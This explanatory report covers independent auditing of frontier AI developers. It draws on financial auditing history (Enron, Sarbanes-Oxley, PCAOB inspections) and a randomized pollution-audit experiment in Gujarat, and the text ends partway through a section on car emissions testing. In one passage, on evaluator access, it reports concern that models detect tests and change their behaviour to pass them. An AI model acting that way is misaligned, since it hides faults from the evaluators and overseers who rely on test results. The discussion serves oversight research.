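# Independent Auditing and Reporting of Frontier AI Companies

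## What independence from an audited company means

Independent auditing of frontier AI companies means that outsiders check what these companies report about their models and their own conduct. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build AI models that are among the most capable of the day. Governments, insurers, business customers and the public want to know how much computation went into a model, what has gone wrong with it, and how it performed in safety tests. The company has this information. It records the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. Its staff are usually the first to learn of an incident, such as an AI system taking actions that nobody assigned to it, and its researchers test the model before release.

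Most of what reaches the public is therefore self-reporting. A company often releases a new model with a system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, but details of how the testers reached their results can be scant, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A reader of the card cannot tell whether the company softened a bad result or left it out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for outside checks for this reason and cites the poor record of self-checking in other industries. Several of its 48 contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they stand to benefit from demand for such work.

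### Evaluations, audits and third parties

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or whether it deceives its users. An audit is a broader check of a company's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria, and the auditor uses information that the company does not publish. Part of an audit is verification, which Brundage and colleagues define as confirming that a specific claim, such as a training compute figure, is true. A model can do well in every evaluation while its developer fails the audit, for instance because the developer tested one version and released another.

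Independence also depends on who does the checking. The first party is the company itself. A second party has a contract with the company and a stake in the result, like a bank that examines a model before building it into its own services. A third party is neither part of the company nor a customer whose contract gives it a stake in the result. In AI, the usual third parties are government testing institutes and non-profit research groups, and those that test models or review a developer's risk assessment are called evaluators. Some companies have an internal audit department with some freedom from the product teams. Brundage and colleagues do not count such a department's work as independent, and this report also treats the department as a first party.

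Independence requires more than being a third party. OpenAI and Anthropic each met the definition of a third party when they assessed the safety of each other's systems in 2025, but few readers would call a direct competitor disinterested.

### Finding a breach and reporting it

Accounting researchers have worked on this problem for longer than anyone in AI. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined audit quality as the probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, count this among the two most cited definitions in the field. The other, which DeFond and Zhang proposed in 2014, equates better auditing with greater assurance that the financial reports are of high quality. This definition is broader, since an audit can add assurance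 without finding a breach. DeAngelo's is more useful here because it separates discovering a breach from reporting it, and an auditor can fail at each for different reasons.

In AI, the breach might be an undisclosed training run, an incident missing from the developer's reports, or an unreported failure on a safety test. The chance of finding one depends mostly on access. An evaluator who can only send questions to a model and read the answers will not learn how much compute the developer used to train it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the lowest level of audit they describe, a review of several weeks in which reviewers take the company's statements largely at face value, cannot detect an undisclosed training run.

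Access also includes having enough time. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the model Astra before its release. It got four, and it narrowed the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions of third-party evaluations, states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Even entirely honest evaluators could miss something for lack of time. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly detect tests and change their behaviour to pass them, which could hide a fault even from an auditor whose contract grants full access.

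The chance that an auditor reports what it finds depends on its independence, but it also needs enough access to find a breach in the first place. In a hypothetical case, an outside evaluator would report any breach it found but has only a 20% chance of finding one, so the chance that a breach is reported is 20% (0.2 × 1). An employee has a 90% chance of finding the same breach but only a 10% chance of making it public, which gives 9% (0.9 × 0.1). The breach would probably go unreported in either case. Brundage and colleagues write that companies have the access but lack the credibility, while third parties may be free of conflicts but often lack the access.

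The two halves overlap somewhat. An auditor who would rather not find a breach can search less thoroughly, and a developer can restrict what it shows an unwelcome auditor.

### Five threats to an auditor's judgement

In its international code of ethics for the profession, the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of independence. An auditor has independence of mind, or independence in fact, when nothing compromises its professional judgement. It has independence in appearance when it has no ties so significant that a "reasonable and informed third party" would probably conclude that something had compromised that judgement. This third party is an imagined observer who knows the relevant facts, not the one carrying out the audit. Appearance matters because outsiders cannot inspect an auditor's mind and can only look at its ties. DeAngelo's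 definition also depends on what the market believes about the auditor.

IESBA sorts the threats to an accountant's judgement into five categories, and all of them have a counterpart in AI.

- Self-interest: a financial or other interest sways the auditor. Many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that they would be examining.
- Self-review: the auditor has to judge earlier work of its own. An evaluator who helped a developer design its safety tests would be in this position if it later assessed whether those tests were adequate.
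- Advocacy: the auditor promotes the client's cause to the point of losing objectivity. The consulting firm Accenture has agreed to evaluate Anthropic's AI from the inside, and another part of its business with Anthropic is to promote the use of Anthropic's tools by companies.
- Familiarity: a long or close relationship makes the auditor too sympathetic. A former employee of a developer may find it hard to doubt the work of old colleagues.
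- Intimidation: actual or perceived pressure deters the auditor from acting objectively. An evaluator may expect that a damaging report will cost it early access to the next model.

One tie can create several threats at once. An evaluator that fears losing its access, for example, also has a self-interest problem. Under the code, an accountant must remove the circumstance that creates the threat, apply safeguards that reduce it to an acceptable level, or turn down the work. For some ties, turning down the work is the only option. This rule is hard to apply to AI because few people have the expertise and many of them have worked for a developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise for recent employees. If a long cooling-off period (a period when a person may not move between an auditor and a company it audits) would exclude too many experts, recent employees could do narrow technical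 work on an audit without leading it.

### When a truthful report pays

A list of threats does not show how large a safeguard has to be. A simple calculation helps. Suppose that an auditor has found a breach and must decide what to write. A truthful report may lose it the client. Let V be the value of future work with that client and p the chance that a bad report loses it, so that honesty costs the auditor p × V on average. A false report pleases the client, but somebody may find out. Let q be the chance of that discovery and L the penalty, so that lying costs q × L on average. An auditor who weighs only these costs reports truthfully if

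q × L > p × V

Suppose V is $5 million, or about five times the fee for an audit of several months at the second of Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels. They estimate, with a great deal of uncertainty, that such an audit might cost around $1 million or more. If p is 0.5, honesty costs $2.5 million on average, so the penalty must exceed $2.5 million divided by q.

| Value of future work (V) | Chance that a bad report loses it (p) | Chance of discovery (q) | Penalty (L) must exceed |
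|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 0.5 | 0.1 | $25 million |
| $5 million | 0.5 | 0.5 | $5 million |
| $5 million | 0 | any chance above 0 | $0 |

In the last row the client cannot dismiss the auditor, and any penalty is enough. The first row is troubling for AI because an auditor the size of Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator known for its tests of deception, could hardly pay $25 million. Brundage and colleagues put its staff at 15 to 20 people. A fine larger than an auditor can pay adds nothing to the threat of bankruptcy. Better detection, or removing the client's power to dismiss the auditor, would do more than a larger fine.

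The penalty can be the loss of other clients rather than a fine. As Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, explain DeAngelo's reasoning, auditors bid low for a new client and earn the money back in later years, once they know the client's business. Those later earnings are the V of the inequality, and they give the client bargaining power. But the auditor's other clients may leave if the cheating comes to light, so their fees serve as a "collateral bond" for its honesty. A large firm has more to lose than a small one and should therefore be more independent. Simunic and Stein called the argument mechanistic and objected that nobody had yet demonstrated the learning curve it depends on.

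The bond looks weak for AI auditors in any case. Suppose an auditor's only penalty is losing other clients worth $5 million each. Using the figures in the first row, it would need more than five such clients, and all of them would have to leave, for the bond to hold. There are few frontier developers. Accountants often treat a client as a threat to independence once it brings in 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, and Brundage and colleagues doubt that auditors of frontier AI could keep each client below such a threshold.

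Evidence from finance suggests that a valuable client does not always corrupt its auditor. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) studied how local offices of audit firms treated their larger clients. Among companies in possible distress, the larger clients were more likely to receive a going-concern report, in which the auditor warns that the company may not survive. The paper attributes this to auditors protecting their reputations. In terms of the inequality, L grew enough along with V to keep the auditors honest. Whether it would do so in AI depends on whether anyone can expose a false report and make the auditor suffer for it.

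Even in finance that is far from certain. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) examined 533 cases in which companies had misrepresented their accounts, and found that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had charged the auditor who signed them in 93 (17%). If discovery led to a penalty that rarely, the $25 million in the first row would have to rise to about $147 million. This somewhat overstates the problem, because some of those auditors were presumably victims of the fraud themselves, and an auditor can lose clients and lawsuits without being charged by the SEC.

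The calculation leaves out bias. It describes an auditor who knows the truth and decides whether to tell it, but an auditor who depends on a client may come to believe the milder reading of an ambiguous result. A larger fine does little to prevent sincere mistakes. This is a reason to prefer remedies that reduce V or p, because they weaken the motive to favor the milder reading.

V can also be future access to a developer's models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit evaluator, says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from using their products without paying for all of the computing power. It has also disclosed that this free use and its work with unreleased models encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". An evaluator that loses access to unreleased models can no longer do the research that depends on them, and Brundage and colleagues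 warn that this prospect may put implicit pressure on evaluators to avoid unwelcome findings. So the developer still controls p, even when the evaluator is an unpaid non-profit. But a non-profit may have a larger L than its budget suggests if its donors support it for its candour and would leave over a false report.

### Five questions to ask of any audit

Each party's position in this calculation depends on the terms of the arrangement, and an observer can identify those terms by asking five questions. The questions apply equally to audits of a bank's accounts, a factory's emissions and an AI model's safety tests.

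1. Who chooses the auditor? A company that can choose can also dismiss, which raises p. It can also shop around, and pick from several honest auditors the one with the mildest methods.
2. Who pays? Under the auditee-pays model the audited company (the auditee) selects and pays its own auditor, and V includes all the fees to come. Money from insurers, a regulator's fund or a levy on the industry would loosen that tie, but there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat being one of the few exceptions.
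3. Who grants access? The answer largely settles what the auditor can find, and where the company can refuse access next time, it adds to V as well.
4. Who controls publication? An auditor may report a breach faithfully to the company and the public may never hear of it. Some contracts contain a redaction right, the company's power to have passages removed before publication. If the redacted passages held the evidence, outsiders will also find it harder to detect a false conclusion, and q falls.
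5. Who can punish a false report? Somebody has to be able to discover it, which sets q, and to impose a cost, which sets L. In the United States the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has inspected and disciplined the auditors of listed companies since the scandals at Enron and elsewhere, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for the auditors of AI.

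## Financial auditing after Enron

The PCAOB exists because of Enron, a Houston energy trading company that went bankrupt on December 2, 2001. Enron was then the seventh-largest listed company in the United States. Arthur Andersen, one of the five biggest accounting firms in the world, had approved Enron's accounts year after year, although some Andersen partners had doubts about them.

### How Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts

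Enron made its finances look better by moving assets and debts into partnerships that it counted as separate businesses. Its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran some of these partnerships and profited from their deals with Enron. Andersen helped to design the deals and then audited the resulting accounts. *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2002) reports that Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and about $27 million for consulting in 2000. The audit fee was unusually high. *Enron Audit Fee Raises Some Brows* (Los Angeles Times, 2002) found that nine large energy companies paid an average of $3 million for their audits, although the complexity of Enron's business may explain part of the gap.

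Andersen knew that the accounts were risky. In February 1999 David Duncan, who led the audit, briefed the audit committee of Enron's board, the directors who oversee the accounts and the auditor. In his notes for the meeting, he described many of Enron's practices as ones that "push limits". A colleague confirmed through a lawyer that Duncan had told the committee this, but the committee's chairman did not recall it. Andersen did not ask for any change, and no director requested a second opinion. Two years later, 14 senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and decided to keep it. In March 2001, at Enron's request, Andersen removed Carl Bass, a senior partner, from oversight of the Enron audit.

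In DeAngelo's terms, Andersen failed more at reporting problems than at discovering them. It had seen much of the danger and told the audit committee some of it, but it gave investors an opinion that the accounts were sound. In October 2001 Enron had to reduce its shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion because Andersen had concluded that a method it had itself recommended broke the accounting rules.

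Andersen told Congress that it had made "honest errors" (Accountancy Age, *Andersen in second Enron probe*, 2001). When a committee of Enron's board criticised the firm, an Andersen partner dismissed the findings as "nothing more than a self-review" (CNN Money, *Enron scathed in report*, 2002). His objection was fair, since the committee was part of Enron's board. But the Senate subcommittee, which had subpoena power and no stake in Enron, also faulted the board for letting Andersen, its outside auditor, do consulting and internal auditing.

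Andersen could have afforded to lose Enron, whose $52 million in annual fees was well under 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue of more than $9 billion. If Andersen expected five more years of such fees ($260 million) and a 50% chance that a truthful report would lose them, that report would have cost it $130 million on average. If a scandal would cost one year's revenue, a truthful report was the better choice financially as long as the chance of discovery was above about 1.4%.

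Andersen's partners had little reason to expect such a penalty, however. In June 2001 the SEC had fined the firm $7 million over its audits of another client, Waste Management, which was about what Enron paid Andersen in seven weeks. Duncan's career also depended on one client, while he would share any damage to the firm's reputation with thousands of colleagues. The threat of losing its reputation may therefore be enough to deter a firm without deterring the partner who signs the opinion.

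In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff had destroyed Enron documents. Clients left, and the firm gave up auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* seven months after Enron's bankruptcy. The Act bans auditors from selling certain other services to the listed companies they audit, including bookkeeping, valuations, internal auditing and the design of financial information systems. Auditors may still sell these companies tax advice if the company's audit committee approves it in advance. The ban limits how much an auditor can earn from a client and prevents the auditor from reviewing its own work, but the client still pays for the audit.

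The lead partner on an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years. This rule on auditor selection applies only to the partner, so the firm can keep the client indefinitely. But a partner in Duncan's position now knows that a successor will take over the client and may notice what the predecessor let through.

The Act also imposes a one-year cooling-off period. A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive, chief financial officer or chief accountant worked on that company's audit for the firm during the previous year. This rule too concerns who pays the auditor, since a client can also reward an auditor with a well-paid job. The rule is modest, and it would not have applied to Enron's chief accounting officer, who had left Andersen too many years earlier.

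The audit committee is now responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor, and its members may not take other fees from the company. The Act thus takes the choice of auditor away from the managers whose accounts are under review. Enron's audit committee already had a duty to ensure the auditor's independence, but most of the board's outside directors had financial ties to Enron, and the committee's members never telephoned Andersen about Enron between meetings. Managers still have some influence. The PCAOB interviewed more than 250 committee chairs in 2025 and heard that informal talks with management play a meaningful role in judging the auditor, as Mondaq reports in *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*.

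Finally, the Act created the PCAOB to find and punish bad audits. Before 2002, accounting firms mostly reviewed one another. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors read the working papers from selected audits. The board can fine a firm, bar an accountant, or withdraw the registration a firm needs to audit listed companies.

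The PCAOB's money comes mainly from a levy on listed companies and brokers, so it does not depend on fees from the firms it inspects, but the SEC appoints its members and approves its budget. The PCAOB must also keep its criticism of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problem within 12 months. In March 2026, it released such criticism of one firm that had not fixed the problem in time (PCAOB, 2026).

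Law and regulation largely settle the two remaining questions, access and publication. Company officers may not mislead or coerce the auditor, and a listed company must publish the auditor's opinion with its annual accounts. The company can still dismiss an auditor who displeases it, but it must announce any change of auditor within four business days and disclose recent disagreements.

### The evidence on inspection

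Many reforms took effect at about the same time, so a simple comparison of audits before and after 2002 cannot isolate the effect of inspection. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, instead compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. These auditors all had to register with the PCAOB, but some governments, including China's, kept its inspectors out. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect issued going-concern warnings more often and were more likely to report serious weaknesses in their clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways that affect audits, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment would provide.

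*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) used differences in when the new oversight regime reached companies, which depended on their auditor and financial year-end. Investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news once the regime covered its auditor, which suggests that they trusted the numbers more, though it does not show whether the accounts were more accurate.

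Inspection also drove weak auditors out of the market. *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) counted more than 600 small audit firms that left after the Act. By several measures they were worse than the firms that stayed, and their former clients were more likely to receive a going-concern warning from the next auditor. Some of these extra warnings may reflect caution rather than better judgement, since an auditor who fears an inspector has a reason to warn too often. The American market could absorb the loss of 600 small firms, but losing even five would noticeably reduce capacity in a field with a few dozen evaluators.

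The PCAOB's own figures are harder to interpret. A deficiency in Part I.A of an inspection report means that the auditor lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion. The accounts may still have been correct. Inspectors also choose audits largely by risk, according to Thomson Reuters, in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, so the rates do not describe the average audit. In 2025 they examined parts of 780 audits at 143 firms. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, gives these rates:

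| Audit firms | Deficient audits, 2024 | Deficient audits, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four, US (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| Other US firms outside the global networks, over 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms outside the global networks, 100 or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |

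Either the audits improved greatly in one year or the inspectors became more lenient. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, leans towards the second explanation. If the Big Four had kept improving at the pace they had since 2022, their rate would have been 17%, and the PCAOB had offered no study to explain the rest of the improvement. Inspection results for the foreign members of the global networks got slightly worse under the same regulator. This makes a breakthrough in auditing technique unlikely, since the networks could have shared it, but it is also evidence against a general softening of inspections. In Canada, where a separate regulator inspects auditors, the rate of significant findings fell only from 24% to 23% (Canadian Public Accountability Board, 2026). The PCAOB's chairman said in October 2026 that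 his staff were still looking for the causes.

### Should companies have to change audit firms?

Congress did not require companies to change audit firms periodically, but asked the General Accounting Office, its own audit agency, to study the idea. The agency advised against it in 2003, and the large firms estimated that an audit would cost over 20% more in a new firm's first year than in later years. The PCAOB revived the idea in 2011 and later dropped it after opposition from companies and Congress. Since 2016, the European Union has generally required a change after ten years, with extensions allowed.

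Italy has had a mandatory auditor rotation rule since 1975, with a limit of nine years. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that incoming auditors there worked about 17% more hours in their first year and charged about 16% less. It also found some evidence that the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than later. New auditors therefore seem to lose money at first while they learn the business, as DeAngelo assumed. Rotation limits how long an auditor can earn that money back, which weakens the client's influence over the auditor, but it also gives the public several years of less experienced auditing.

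Changing only the audit partner may be cheaper than changing the whole firm. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) studied China, where researchers can see auditors' corrections to draft accounts. Corrections were more frequent in a departing partner's last year, presumably because the partner didn't want to leave embarrassing errors behind, and in the successor's first year.

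### Two failures under the new rules

After doing badly in PCAOB inspections, KPMG began to hire people from the PCAOB. From 2015 to 2017, some of these recruits obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from an employee still at the PCAOB. KPMG staff then reviewed and revised the working papers for some of those audits after the firm had issued its opinions. The scheme ended when somebody inside KPMG reported it. In 2019 the SEC fined the firm $50 million for the scheme and for cheating by its auditors on training exams.

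Inspecting a sample of audits deters bad work only if the auditor cannot predict the sample. KPMG had the list of audits to be inspected, so it could improve those files and neglect the others. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's cooling-off period did not help because it covers auditors who join a client, not inspectors who join an auditor. Similarly, an AI developer that learns an evaluation's questions in advance can train its model on them.

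Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. *EY failed to check Wirecard bank statements for 3 years* (Financial Times, 2020) reports that for three years EY relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee and did not ask a Singapore bank directly whether it held large sums for the company. Unlike Andersen, which had kept its doubts from investors, EY missed a fraud that a basic check might have exposed. The Financial Times had published allegations against Wirecard for years, and in April 2020 KPMG, hired by Wirecard's supervisory board for a special investigation, reported that it could not verify much of the company's reported business.

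Wirecard was not listed in the United States, so we can learn little about the PCAOB from the case, but it shows how weak the penalties can be elsewhere. At the time, German law capped an auditor's liability for negligence towards a listed client at €4 million. In 2023 the German audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new listed clients for two years, which probably hurt EY more than the fine. The head of the regulator had lost his post after it emerged that he had traded in Wirecard shares.

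### The PCAOB in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC. The Senate dropped the provision after its parliamentarian ruled that it did not qualify for the fast-track budget procedure. In July the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, resigned at the request of the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins.

The PCAOB and the SEC together started 39 cases against auditors in 2025, a third fewer than in 2024, and penalties fell by 66% to $17.9 million (The Brattle Group, *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover*, 2026). The PCAOB completed 28 auditing cases in 2025 before Williams left and five afterwards (Cornerstone Research, *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*).

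The SEC then cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million, and the board chair's pay by 52%. Atkins described the levy on companies as a tax and called the budget review a check on the board's power (SEC, 2026). The PCAOB has approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which the SEC must still approve (Umesh, 2026). That would be 12% less than in 2025.

Some of the rules are also under review. In June 2026 the PCAOB proposed dropping a 2024 requirement that the largest audit firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it planned to close its office for investors' concerns (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

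The board still inspects hundreds of audits a year, however, and in November 2026 it divided its enforcement staff into five specialised units (Ceresney, June and Flinn, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*, 2026). The SEC is also hiring for a new group that will pursue auditors itself. This could give firms less reason to delay cases. The PCAOB must keep its cases confidential until they end, and the SEC's chief accountant complained that firms delay them for that reason (National Law Review, *Reading Between the Lines*, 2026). But the SEC started only two cases against auditors in 2025, so it has yet to show that it will fill the gap.

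### Can other pressures outweigh the client's money?

Defenders of the auditee-pays model in finance argue that liability, reputation and inspection together keep auditors honest enough. The research gives them some support. Lamoreaux's study shows that inspection probably improves client-paid audits, but because clients paid all the auditors he compared, it cannot show whether auditors would do even better if someone else paid them.

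Damage to an auditor's reputation can drive clients away even where lawsuits are unlikely to succeed. *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?* (Weber, Willenborg and Zhang, 2008) studied the aftermath of a fraud at ComROAD, a German company that had invented most of its sales while KPMG was its auditor. The shares of KPMG's other clients fell by about 3% around the main revelations, and more clients than usual left the firm. Fear of lawsuits could hardly explain this, because investors in Germany had little chance of suing an auditor successfully. Still, the prospect of reputational damage did not prevent the failures at ComROAD, Enron or Wirecard, and such damage comes only after someone has exposed a failure.

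In the United States, liability and inspection partly make up for this. Investors can sue an auditor over false accounts, and an inspector may find a poor audit before the company fails. The model seems tolerable while both work, but the events of 2025 suggest that inspection depends on political support that can disappear within months.

AI evaluators work under far weaker versions of these pressures. Reputation is the strongest, but the public rarely learns that a safety test was done badly, whereas a bankruptcy or corrected accounts often expose a bad audit. Liability is mostly untested. Evaluators usually contract with the developer, and a person harmed by a model would struggle to prove that a flawed evaluation caused the harm. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, which might attract more people to the field but would lower the penalty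 for some mistakes.

No counterpart to the PCAOB inspects AI evaluators' work. Finance also has protections that apply before any inspection. A listed company must have an audit, publish the auditor's opinion and explain any change of auditor. AI evaluators that need confidential information from developers mostly get it through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and a developer can often drop an evaluator without telling anyone why.

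## Experiments on who chooses and pays the inspector

The best evidence on what happens when clients neither choose nor pay their auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state's environmental regulator. About half of the factories kept hiring their own pollution auditors, and the rest had to accept an auditor whom the researchers chose at random and paid.

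### How plants bought their audits

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat required plants with high pollution potential to send a yearly audit to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. An audit team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollutants, and reported to both the plant and the board.

The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for an inaccurate report. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure.

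These safeguards did not work, apparently because plants paid too little for proper audits. Plants under this system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200. Many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported at such prices. The board considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review. Industry then sued to have the audits abolished because the board did not follow up on them, but lost.

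### What the experiment changed

The study covered all 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to submit this kind of audit. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system with four changes and left the other 240 under the old one.

- Choice: the researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Payment: a central pool of research money paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees ($900), which covered the cost of a proper audit and a small profit.
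- Backchecks: staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, with the same methods and at the same points in the plant, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds of a backcheck but got no warning of one.
- Pay for accuracy: in the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned $1,050 per audit. The least accurate quarter earned $700 and the quarter above them $800.

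In terms of the truthful-reporting inequality, the lottery and the pool took away the plant's power over the auditor's future fees, and the backchecks raised the chance that a false report would be discovered.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges measure pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. They could then compare reported with actual pollution in both groups.

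### False reports under the old system

The clearest case is suspended particulate matter, the fine solids and droplets in smoke, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit, and 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of it. In the backchecks, only 19% of readings fell in that range and 59% were above the limit, which ruled out the possibility that plants were cleaning their smoke just enough to comply. Auditors were apparently inventing numbers that showed compliance without looking too good.

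Some audit reports overstated pollution. The backchecks found more plants with very low pollution than the auditors reported, presumably because writing down a number just under the limit cost less than taking a measurement.

The table compares the two systems. A standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average, which lets the researchers combine different pollutants.

| | Old system | New system |
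|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to backchecks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Average gap between audit and backcheck, in standard deviations | −0.30 | about −0.09 |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The gap in the last row is larger than it looks. Biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of water pollution, had a standard deviation of 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water received no further treatment elsewhere, and the legal limit was 30. Understating a reading by 0.3 standard deviations would hide about 60 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit.

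In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, so the researchers could compare each firm with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new system, so better auditors do not explain the improvement. This is evidence against a remedy that relies on finding auditors of good character, because these firms' honesty depended on the terms of the job.

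Under each system, between 26% and 36% of plants filed no audit in a given year. Duflo and colleagues found signs that the plants that did not file under the old system included some especially dirty ones.

### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured emissions in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mainly because of cleaner waste water. The difference in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the result. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. However, they had good reason to think the high readings were genuine, because these plants had a record of violations.

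The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The reductions came almost entirely from the worst polluters, because the board rarely punished smaller violations. It issued a closure warning or an order to cut off power for more than 70% of readings above ten times the limit, but for less than 10% of readings below 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed a plant's behaviour only when it expected punishment.

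The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They call these figures tentative, and the cost includes only part of what plants spent on cleaning up.

### Which of the four changes mattered?

Every plant under the new system got all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. The study had too few plants to test the changes separately.

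When pay for accuracy began in the second year, reported pollution under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not assign it at random, and something else might have changed at the same time. Backchecks probably mattered as well. Auditors who had recently been backchecked became more accurate at plants under the old system, presumably because they realised that those plants could be backchecked too.

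Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor with higher pay and no backchecks could keep the extra money or share it with the plant. Backchecks would do little if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still attract business. A randomly assigned auditor paid $200 could not afford to take the measurements. This reasoning is plausible, but it also means that random assignment alone cannot be assumed to cut false reports by 80%.

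### The scheme after the researchers left

The board approved changes to its audit scheme in 2012 and issued the new version in January 2015, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a summary by 3ie, which helped fund the study. Auditors now receive a fixed fee, and academic experts recheck their work. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network the four economists belong to, adds that software has assigned auditors at random across the state since March 2015. This means that neither officials nor plants choose the auditor.

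Under the statewide scheme, unlike in the experiment, plants again pay for their audits, though at a price they cannot negotiate, and neither account of the scheme mentions the bonus for accuracy. Neither account reports any results, so the evidence that the scheme works still comes from the two years when researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them. Duflo and colleagues warned that the effect could fade, for example if the people doing the backchecks began to collude with the auditors.

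The blogger gulzar05 (2015) doubted that the experiment had been necessary. He argued that auditors whom a plant picks and pays will obviously be worse than independent ones, and that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random to small public works such as school buildings. The complaint is fair in that Gujarat's audit market was unusually corrupt, so the same reform would have less to correct in most other places. But he also granted that the study helped officials overcome resistance inside the board.

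India has since adopted part of this idea nationwide. The Environment Audit Rules of August 2025 provide for assigning auditors at random and bar them from projects in which they have a financial, family or professional interest, as Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the system will still need repeat audits by the regulators and pooled fees, so that plants do not pay auditors directly. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises gaps in transparency and in the allocation of authority. Random assignment seems to be the easiest part of the Gujarat package to copy.

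### Drivers who shop for a pass

In New York State, private garages carry out car emissions tests at a fixed price, and drivers choose which garage to use. A garage cannot charge more for a lenient test, but a satisfied driver may come back for repairs and servicing, which can be worth thousands of dollars a year.

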